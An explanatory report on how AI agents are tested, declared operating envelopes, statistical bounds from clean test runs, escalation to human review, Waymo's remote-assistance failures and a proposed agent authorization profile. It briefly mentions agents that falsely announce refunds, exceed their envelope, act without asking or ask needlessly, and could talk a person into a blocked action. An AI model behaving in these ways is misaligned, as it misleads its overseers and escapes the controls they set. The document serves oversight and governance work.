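# What AI agents were tested on: evaluation coverage, operating envelopes and escalation to human review

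## Offline evaluation, operating envelopes and what an untested action means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting in a loop, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with software that turns some of the model's text into actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, break the loop into planning, acting and observing, and do not count a system without this loop as an agent. Developers test an agent on a finite set of tasks before it is put into use. Users then give it tasks of their own, some of which resemble nothing in the tests.

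For example, a customer-service agent for an online shop might have three tools, or outside functions it can use: one looks up an order, one issues a refund and one changes a delivery address. Each use of a tool is a tool call. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, the agent calls the lookup tool with the order number, reads the price and delivery date, calls the refund tool with an amount, and writes a reply. The full record of messages, calls and results is the trajectory. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a similar agent, with tools for tracking orders and starting refunds. Such agents are also in commercial use. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers and financial firms in 2026 and found that companies give customer-facing agents a narrow scope and strict guardrails because their reputation is at stake.

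### How a developer tests the agent

Offline evaluation means running the agent on prepared tasks or recorded data, away from real users and live systems. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example of a test in which the agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, call the refund tool with an amount no higher than 100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. The test also checks the shop's records to confirm that the refund went through, because an agent can announce a refund that never happened. A second language model often plays the customer in such tests.

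The same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so developers run each task several times. Anthropic points out that an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* adds two narrower checks for agents with tools: whether the agent picked the right tool and whether it passed the right arguments, such as the order number the customer gave.

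### Four sets that are easy to confuse

Suppose the shop runs 300 test conversations, all in English, each about a single order paid by card, with refunds of up to $100 for late or broken goods. The evaluated set is the tasks, conditions and actions that these tests cover.

The operating envelope is the declared set of tasks, conditions and actions within which the agent may work without case-by-case human review. Here the shop declares refunds of up to $100 and address changes on orders still in the warehouse. The shop's programmers set the agent's technical permissions by giving it the same account as the human staff, so its refund tool accepts any amount up to the full price of the order. Customers, rather than the shop, determine how the agent is actually used. They ask about gift cards and orders split across two parcels, some write in Spanish, and one wants the money sent to her sister.

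None of these sets has to contain another. A careful tester includes a $400 refund request to see whether the agent hands it over to a person, so that request is in the evaluated set but outside the envelope. If the agent issues the $400 anyway, it acts outside its envelope but within its permissions, because only its instructions ruled the refund out. A $30 refund request in Spanish is inside the envelope but was never tested.

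The coverage gap is the part of actual use that lies outside the evaluated set. It is most troublesome inside the operating envelope, as with the Spanish refund, because there the agent acts without human review on cases it wasn't tested on.

Published definitions sometimes combine what an agent is declared fit to do with what it has been tested on. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an operational envelope by five components: permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties that must always hold, regulations, and a level of autonomy. Their sample agent, a financial compliance analyst, may flag a suspicious transaction but may not approve a loan. They intend the envelope to cover work that has been both authorised and validated. In their pilot, however, testing fell well short of what was declared. Test scenarios generated from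 a formal model of each industry's rules reached 48.3% coverage, measured against 125 regulatory requirements, while the more common method of inventing customer personas reached 33.1%. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deciding on agent deployments, instead distinguishes the envelope a team requests from the one it receives. Beyond the request, authorisation requires technical support, legal permission and an accountable person who accepts the remaining risk.

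In testing, a declared envelope supplies the denominator for measuring coverage. Nobody can list every task an agent might meet, so a claim of 80% coverage is meaningless until someone defines what is being covered. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes sampling a declared operating space in a structured way and claiming coverage against that declaration. Makers of driverless cars do much the same when they test against an operational design domain, the conditions for which they designed the system. The resulting percentage doesn't account for anything the declaration omits. For example, a shop whose declaration doesn't mention language can test its whole envelope without testing how the agent handles Spanish-speaking customers.

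*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 43 benchmarks, or shared test sets, with 72,342 tasks in total, onto 1,016 US occupations. The tasks are heavily weighted towards programming, while human labour and economic value are concentrated in other categories.

### Ways for an action to be new

No real conversation repeats a test conversation word for word, so in a literal sense everything an agent does in use is new. What matters is whether an action has a close counterpart in the evaluated set, and it can lack one in several respects. All of the following are refunds:

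- The task may be new. A customer wants money back for a half-used subscription, and every refund in the tests concerned goods in a box.
- The shop adds a tool for store credit after testing ends, and the agent settles a refund claim with that.
- The arguments may fall outside the tested range, as when the agent passes the refund tool an amount in yen after 300 tests in dollars.
- The order of steps may be new. The agent changes the delivery address and then refunds the same order. The tests included both calls, though never one after the other, and together they can send a customer the goods and the money.
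- Scale can change. After a product recall the agent issues 4,000 refunds of $20 in one afternoon.
- The surroundings can change too. The payment provider is having an outage, the refund call returns an error although the money has moved, and the agent tries again.

Checks on individual calls miss the fourth and fifth cases. For example, a $100 limit on each call stops none of the 4,000 refunds. *AI-GRACE* therefore requires the deployment decision to cover sequence and aggregate exposure. Smaller departures can also matter. OpenAI recommends testing edge cases such as a message containing only the word "returns", two requests in one message, and a tool that labels the order number "on", which an agent might easily misread.

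### What a clean test run establishes

Suppose the agent passes all 300 tests. Its true failure rate need not be zero, since an agent that fails once in 500 requests will get through 300 without a slip more often than not. Statistics can put a ceiling on the rate, though. If the agent fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Any higher rate would have shown at least one failure with more than 95% probability. Solving

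(1 − p)^n = 0.05

gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and for large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported a run of operations without complications, for cases where n exceeds 30. For 300 clean tests the bound is about 1%. For 50 it is about 6%, which is worth remembering beside Anthropic's advice that 20 to 50 tasks make a good start. Anthropic means a start on noticing large changes during early development, and a suite of that size does serve for that.

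Test results can easily fail to be independent. If the 300 results come from ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the agent behaves much the same way on each attempt at a task, the evidence about fresh tasks is closer to that from 30 tests than from 300, and the bound is closer to 10%. Leftover files or a shared shortage of memory can also make runs pass or fail together. A developer who repairs the agent until all 300 tests pass has guaranteed a clean record, and needs a fresh sample before applying the rule.

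The other condition is that the tests resemble the work. The bound applies to the population from which the developer drew the tests and to nothing else. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split a system's overall accuracy into a part with enough data behind it and a blind part, each weighted by its share of use. The same identity works for failures:

overall failure rate = (1 − b) × (rate on sampled work) + b × (rate on unsampled work),

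where b is the unsampled share. Let 5% of the shop's requests be in Spanish, with no Spanish tests. The 300 clean tests hold the first rate to about 1%. They place no limit on the second, which could in principle be 100%. The most that the tests alone guarantee is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%.

More tests of the same kind barely help. With 3,000 clean English conversations the guarantee improves only to 5.1%, and it can never fall below 5%. Sixty clean tests in Spanish do far more. They bound the Spanish failure rate at about 5%, which brings the total to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5%, or 1.2%. (Two separate 95% bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, so the comparison flatters the second design slightly.)

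### Finding the size of the gap

The example assumed the 5% was known. A developer who has a random sample of real requests can estimate such a figure with the Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The developer sorts the sample into kinds, counts the kinds that appear exactly once, and divides that count by the sample size. If 1,000 requests include 50 kinds that appear only once, roughly 5% of future requests will be of a kind not in the sample.

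The share of use that is poorly supported depends on how finely the developer divides use into kinds. Pal and colleagues studied motion-sensor recordings of activities such as walking and climbing stairs. Their 14 activities became 44 kinds when they added the tilt of the sensor and 78 when they added intensity, and the poorly supported share grew with each refinement. Under a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. At that level of detail, the figure reflects the choice of categories about as much as it reflects actual use. A shop could likewise treat refund requests as one kind or divide them into hundreds by language, payment method and reason.

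The method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this by counting new kinds of failure and ignoring harmless novelty. It gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. The plain 3/n rule is valid only if the developer fixed n in advance. In trials on records of real coding-agent sessions, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Li and colleagues also note that no sampling method can limit the expected harm from failures that are extremely rare and extremely severe.

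Their guarantee requires tests drawn from actual use, or from a set of requests that differs from actual use in a known way. The developer may oversample some kinds of request if the ratio of each kind's share of use to its share of the tests is known and has an upper limit. The ratio has no upper limit for a kind with no tests, which is the same problem as in the Spanish example.

Developers can draw tests from actual use when a product already has users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut real ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, too low by a factor of 21, since the actual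 rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system, and they identify realistic tool use as the central difficulty. Tests of a refund agent would have this problem because the order in an old conversation may already have been refunded.

Work that runs over many steps requires another assumption, about whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, where success is the bad outcome. In its example, the task has four stages and the agent failed all ten test attempts at each stage. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support a claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completion is at most 1% over 169 single-stage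 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that claim for only 10 attempts.

### The argument for bringing in a person, and the objection

Escalation means pausing an action or result and passing the decision to a person. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives a simple software example, in which an agent has a tool that cancels orders. When the agent calls the tool, the run stops until someone approves or rejects the call.

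The basic argument for escalating untested actions is that developers let an agent act alone because it did well in tests, and that reason does not hold where the tests provide no evidence. Someone then has to supply the judgement that testing did not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that more effort will not close this gap. Developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so no one can list their possible action sequences in advance, and thorough testing of many-step behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) lists novelty, uncertainty and high stakes among the conditions that should make an agent hand back control. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a rule under which an agent acts alone inside a "delegation envelope", asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside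 it, with a stricter threshold for graver actions.

The argument stems from a worry that failures in untested work can share a single cause and occur together. Tuan and Sanyal report a trial at a Vietnamese bank of an agent that screened new customers against a sanctions list. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Tests on unaccented names might not reveal such a fault.

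The basic objection is that an agent may be reliable on requests it was never tested on. The 6% figure applies only if the agent gets every Spanish request wrong. If it fails on 10% of them, the total is at most about 1.5%, and if Spanish is no harder for it than English, the total stays at 1%. A developer usually knows something relevant, such as how the underlying model performs in Spanish on other tasks, and the worst-case bound ignores it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on estimating the probability of events that have not yet occurred, recommends using all the available information and warns that cautious 95% upper bounds can backfire when they are used in later decisions.

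Human review delays customers and can wear out reviewers. At 10,000 requests a month, sending the 5% that are in Spanish to a person means 500 reviews and 500 customers waiting, which has to be weighed against the refunds that would otherwise go wrong. Amazon's cloud guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, warns that routing every action through people produces rubber-stamp approvals. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, attributed 4.2% of them to agents that took a consequential step without asking and 1.2% to agents that asked unnecessarily. People probably report deleted files more readily than unnecessary questions, so the two kinds of mistake may be closer in frequency than those figures suggest.

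## Driverless cars: Waymo's operating limits and its calls for human help

Driverless cars have the most developed operating envelopes, with rules for what the car does when conditions fall outside them. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, also employs people to respond to its cars' requests for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that the fleet had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and gave over 400,000 rides a week. There are fairly detailed public records of two Waymo failures, one involving a school bus in Austin and the other during a power cut in San Francisco.

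### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". ASAM, an industry standards association, takes that wording from the 2018 edition of J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE International that defines automated driving terms. The definition names environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A simple domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at any hour, in dry weather or rain but not snow. A motorway system might require a central barrier and no pedestrians.

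The concept has inspired proposals for other kinds of AI, such as the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile for software agents, but it is already established in car safety work. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, bases the limits of a domain on what the car can perceive and how it can move. The domain must cover lighting if low sun blinds the cameras, and road surface if ice lengthens the stopping distance. The developer must then show that the car drives safely within the declared conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

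If a driverless car's operating domain includes rain at night, the developer needs to cover rain at night in simulation, in road tests and in the recorded data used for training and validation. For example, a hypothetical domain with four types of road, three kinds of weather, day and night, and three levels of traffic has 72 combinations. If the recorded data includes 54 of them, it covers 75% of the domain. If the developer then adds whether the traffic lights are working or dark, the number of combinations doubles to 144. If every recording was made with working lights, coverage falls to 37.5%, even though the data and the car haven't changed.

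The attributes a developer thinks to list therefore matter, and several groups have published lists to help. The US road safety regulator built one from more than 50 sources. A laboratory at the University of Waterloo divides the atmosphere alone into temperature, visibility, wind, cloud, precipitation and other things that obscure the view. Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, wrote another with a colleague. It includes the expected frequency of rare things within the domain, such as toll booths and police traffic stops. Hawkins notes that none of these lists is guaranteed to be complete, and that a very detailed domain becomes too large to work with. He suggests starting with a coarse domain and adding detail where it turns out to affect the car, including from experience on the road. With that approach,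 some omissions are discovered only after deployment.

### Leaving the domain

While the car drives, its software has to keep comparing actual conditions with the declared ones. Fraunhofer IKS's *Operational Design Domain* gives the example of a car that leaves its domain, pulls into a nearby roadside parking area and waits for instructions. This response is called the fallback. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the fallback is either to carry on driving or to reach a "minimal risk condition", roughly a stop that leaves little chance of a crash. It applies when the car leaves its domain or a relevant part of the system fails. A Level 3 system on the standard's scale can ask a person in the car to take over. At Level 4, where Waymo places its own system, the car must manage the fallback without a driver.

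The SAE standard is vague about what counts as a good enough stop. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, describes a four-year effort to have SAE add a minimum requirement. Smith argues that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, goes further and suggests that such a car drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds each time it asks for help. The level matters less here than whether waiting for a person is itself safe. Waiting is usually less of a problem for software agents, since pausing a refund, for example, does not block traffic.

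An exit rule also works only if the software recognises that the car has left its operating domain. The software can use a map and a clock to check that the car is in the right city at a permitted hour, but the depth of water on a street is much harder to judge. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Whether or not Waymo's domain excludes standing water, the car won't begin a fallback until it identifies the water as a problem.

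Many difficult scenes fall within the operating limits of Waymo's cars. Temporary cones, a broken traffic light and a stopped school bus are all ordinary parts of city driving, and the cars can request human help in such scenes.

### How a car asks a person

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains how a car gets human help, using the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The car sends a remote assistant a question about which lane the cones close. The assistant can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, view a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and rewind the recording. The car's software uses the assistant's answer along with its other information to choose how to drive. In the hardest cases, the assistant proposes a path for the car to follow. The software controls the steering and brakes throughout, and it may keep the car moving,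 slow it or stop it while waiting for an answer.

Several companies gave more detail in February and March 2026, when they answered questions from Senator Edward Markey. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, wrote that a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, said its assistants can suggest or approve manoeuvres that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". This arrangement resembles the envelope rules proposed for software agents.

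According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the cars send requests for help whenever extra context might be useful, even when the software could confidently proceed without an answer. Nobody watches a given car continuously. Each request goes to an available human assistant certified for that type of question, who answers within seconds on average and then returns to a common pool. The software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant replies. It can also reject advice. In one recorded case, it delayed taking a path that an assistant had suggested because a cyclist was about to enter it.

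Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, roughly one for every 43 vehicles. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The median one-way transmission delay is 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad, a small difference, though the choice of country has drawn much political attention. The number of requests per mile would be more informative, but Waymo withheld it as a trade secret and reported only that the rate has fallen as the software improved. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much spare capacity the assistants normally have.

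### School buses that the cars passed

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down its other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation that October and described the incident in its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that Waymo cars had probably done the same thing before.

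In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

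Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles of driving in July, a month before the faulty release, so those miles were evidence about earlier software. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new that autumn, they undermine safety claims based on mileage, because the earlier miles did not predict how the new software would behave around school buses. The same applies to software agents, whose developers change the underlying model or its instructions far more often than they repeat every test. A clean record on 300 refund conversations is evidence only about the version tested.

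The school bus failures also happened well inside the domain. School buses stop on ordinary streets every school day, and Waymo had designed its cars to stop for them. A domain defines where the car needs to work, but the car can still fail there. An escalation rule triggered only by departures from the domain would have missed these cases, because the place, weather and hour were all within the domain's limits.

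The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 passings of stopped school buses and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. By the district's count, five passings in November came after an earlier software update that Waymo had meant as a fix. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator on 24 November, asked the company whether it had suspended driving at those times or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). The district had asked for a temporary time-of-day restriction, one of the attributes in the J3016 definition. Waymo would have lost some morning and afternoon rides while its engineers checked their repair.

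### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, after the recall, another Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin. The most detailed account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents and issues recommendations it cannot enforce.

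A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car travelling in the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car went past while it waited. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed, and no one was hit.

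The software escalated the decision correctly. It stopped, identified the fact it needed to decide what to do, and asked a human assistant a clear question about it. The failure was the assistant's answer, which the NTSB has not yet explained. Possible causes include video quality, haste, a poor camera angle and the sight of other drivers going past. The assistant was in Michigan, so working from overseas was not a cause.

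Waymo's safeguard against bad advice seems to have been of little use in this situation. The company says its software rejects suggested paths that are unsafe in current conditions, and the sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. But the car had requested help with the signals because it was not certain of its own reading. Software that requests a person's answer because it is uncertain can hardly use its own reading to overrule that answer, so it would need some other check.

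Escalation improves on the car's own judgement only if the person makes fewer mistakes on the cases that reach them. If the car alone would wrongly drive on in 5% of doubtful school bus encounters, an assistant who wrongly answers "No" in 1% of them prevents four failures per hundred encounters, while one who does so in 8% adds three. (These figures are invented, and no public figures exist for Waymo's assistants on this question.) A mistaken "Yes" holds the car for perhaps half a minute longer, but a mistaken "No" sends it past children who are crossing the road. It would therefore be reasonable to require a second person to confirm any answer that releases a car from a legal duty to stop, though this would roughly double the staff time for such questions.

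Waymo's letter to Markey, written five weeks after the incident, describes its checks on assistants. They train on recordings of real events and must pass a test for each type of request. Supervisors review a sample of their answers, and an assistant who makes a mistake faces "instant decertification" until retrained. The certification firm TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025. Most of these measures apply before or after an assistant answers, and none stops a wrong answer from reaching the car.

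As of December 2026, the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that NHTSA was examining 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of came after Waymo had finished installing the recall fix. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* adds that NHTSA closed its original evaluation as it opened the new one. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's aim to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports". The January incident suggests one reason a fix might fall short. The November update addressed cars that drove on because they calculated that they were blocking the bus, but it could do nothing about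 an assistant's mistake.

Waymo replied that it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no school bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but part of the period was summer holiday, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relied on witnesses. He offers a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's cars broke school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. In its letter, Waymo says its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. Both claims can be true, because school bus encounters are such a small share of all driving that a high failure rate there would barely change the overall average.

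### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. Assistants fell behind, and the cars that stood waiting for answers added to the congestion.

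Waymo was slow to disclose how many stoppages there had been. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative at a state regulator's conference in January spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo called the number of stoppages a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for withholding the figure. The number was public by the time city supervisors held a hearing on 2 March. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., so some stalled more than once.

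The effects on emergency services were serious. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, lists at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand, an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars in the way of fire crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. The surge in requests had slowed both the hotline and Waymo's responses to its cars.

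Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the supervisors that the cars coped well in the early hours. As the outage went on into the evening, they met more dark junctions and sent more requests, and the replies slowed. Waymo has not published the actual rates, but an example with invented numbers shows how quickly replies could slow in the way Jain described. If 800 cars each send one request an hour, at random times, about 13 requests arrive each minute. Seven assistants can keep up if each answer takes 30 seconds. If a blackout makes each car ask every four minutes, the same cars send 200 requests a minute, and a pool of 70 assistants can answer only 140, even if no other city needs help. After five minutes, nearly 300 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take about two minutes to reach a person. The real queue would grow a little more slowly, because waiting cars send no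 new requests.

A company that plans its staffing around an average day assumes that requests arrive more or less independently, but in a blackout they share a cause. Counting ten attempts at one task as ten separate tests, as discussed earlier, relies on the same assumption of independence. Each request in San Francisco may well have been sensible on its own, but review capacity that looks ample for single cars may run out when the whole fleet meets the same unfamiliar conditions. Researchers have since built limited reviewer capacity into formal models of when an agent should ask for help.

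Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure." He said the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo suspended service that evening. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the supervisors that the company had first wanted passengers to reach their destinations. That is a fair reason to let passengers finish their trips during a blackout, but it doesn't explain why cars without passengers should have stayed on the road or taken new bookings.

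Smith, writing before Waymo had published its explanation, guessed that the company might lack a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Poor sorting can make delays much longer than a staff shortage would. He also noticed in the pictures that some Waymo cars were blocking others. The order of answers then matters, because answering the third car in a line achieves nothing until the first has moved. A system that handles each car's request separately cannot account for this.

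Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request confirmation. It described these requests as a precaution from its early days that no longer suited a fleet of its size. It can now alert the cars to a regional outage, and Jain told the supervisors that at dark traffic lights during one, "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company also promised more training for its hotline staff and a system for ranking urgent problems. It would not tell the supervisors when it would add capacity.

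There is a good case for this remedy, because the confirmation adds delay and little safety if the cars handle dark junctions well. But Waymo's published evidence that they do is incomplete. Its total of 7,000 crossings does not separate crossings an assistant confirmed from those the cars made alone, and only the unassisted ones show how the cars will perform without the check. To remove a review step safely, a company needs to know how often the reviewers said no and whether they were right.

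The remedy also applies only to power cuts. Koopman was more worried about an earthquake, which could bring down traffic lights, buildings and phone networks together. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now demand proof that Waymo could handle one. Smith raised the possibility that the network fails and the cars cannot reach an assistant. Waymo says that a car which loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. That is plausible for a single car on a normal street, but Waymo has not reported testing it with several hundred cars looking for a kerb in the same few blocks.

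### Limits on the fleet

Companies can also limit how many cars are on the road when help is scarce. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available cars if necessary. Waymo has moved in this direction. It cut its Bay Area fleet before a storm on 18 November 2026 and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco, and the water disabled another. Two stranded cars are a much smaller problem than the 1,593 stoppages during the blackout, though the two events were too different for a strict comparison.

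Waymo and its regulators have also narrowed where the cars may drive. In a June 2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles, NHTSA recorded that the cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, and that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. After more incursions in November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News reports that the ban will last until the company shows that its fixes work. Waymo may still test on the state's freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

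## The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile: writing an agent's limits down

Software agents have no established counterpart to a driverless car's operational design domain. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a World Economic Forum playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes to fill this gap with the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written record of what one agent may do in one workflow. A shop that uses the same agent for refunds and for ordering stock would need two profiles. The Forum argues that companies can increasingly describe what their agents are able to do, but often have no consistent way to decide what to let them do.

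### Two proposals from 2023

The profile's main ideas predate it. Heidy Khlaaf proposed extending operational design domains from cars to AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper she wrote for the security company Trail of Bits. She argued that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model in the abstract, because it has too many possible uses. She noted that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no certificate for a generic vehicle.

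Her version of the domain has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the points where harm can enter or spread, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. An assessor checks every subcategory for hazards, including ones that arise where categories interact. Language is one of the protected characteristics, so a shop using her list would at least have had to think about its Spanish-speaking customers.

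*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, recommends testing whether an agent can do its intended task reliably across the conditions it is likely to meet. Small error rates compound over long tasks. If mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. A developer can test each kind of step separately, but good results don't show that the agent can chain the steps together.

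Since tests cannot anticipate everything, Shavit and colleagues suggested that people approve high-stakes actions and that deployers block some actions entirely. They noted that blocking can fail too, because an agent could persuade someone by email to take the blocked action. They left open how the need for approval should depend on an agent's measured reliability. The Forum's profile has no formula for this either, but it does make someone responsible for the decision and record the evidence behind it.

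### What goes into the profile

An ACAP has seven sections, lettered A to G. Section A gives the agent's purpose and boundaries, and B describes where it works by user, system, data type, language and legal jurisdiction. Section C sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also contains a register of "consequential events", which have significant legal, financial, safety or similar effects. For each event, the register records whether the company can reverse it, what check comes before it and who approves it. Section D covers technical enforcement, and E covers the test evidence. Section F logs incidents and changes, and G holds the signatures and the dates of future reviews.

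A named deployment owner in the business answers for the agent's results and writes Section A. Risk and compliance staff help the owner decide what goes into Section C, engineers design Section D, and developers and subject experts help choose the tests for Section E. A separate risk owner assigns a risk tier, and both owners must sign before the agent goes live. In the shop, the deployment owner might be the head of customer service and the risk owner someone in finance. This split makes sense because the developers know how the refund tool works but probably don't know what a wrong refund costs or how often customers try to cheat.

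### How test results support an authorization

The risk tier determines how much evidence the agent needs. Before release, the agent must pass tests covering normal cases, high-impact edge cases and the consequential events in Section C. The results must be repeatable and tied to a specific version of the system. Much of this testing takes place in a sandbox, a copy of the live system where nothing irreversible can happen, and includes missing information, failing tools and deliberate attacks. The Forum accepts that a sandbox can't reproduce everything, so it recommends starting with narrow authority and widening it through "promotion gates", evidence thresholds the company sets in advance.

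For example, the shop might let its agent refund up to $100 after 300 tests without a failure. To raise the limit to $200, the shop would then need new tests with refunds between $100 and $200, because the agent was not supposed to pay any refunds in that range in the old tests.

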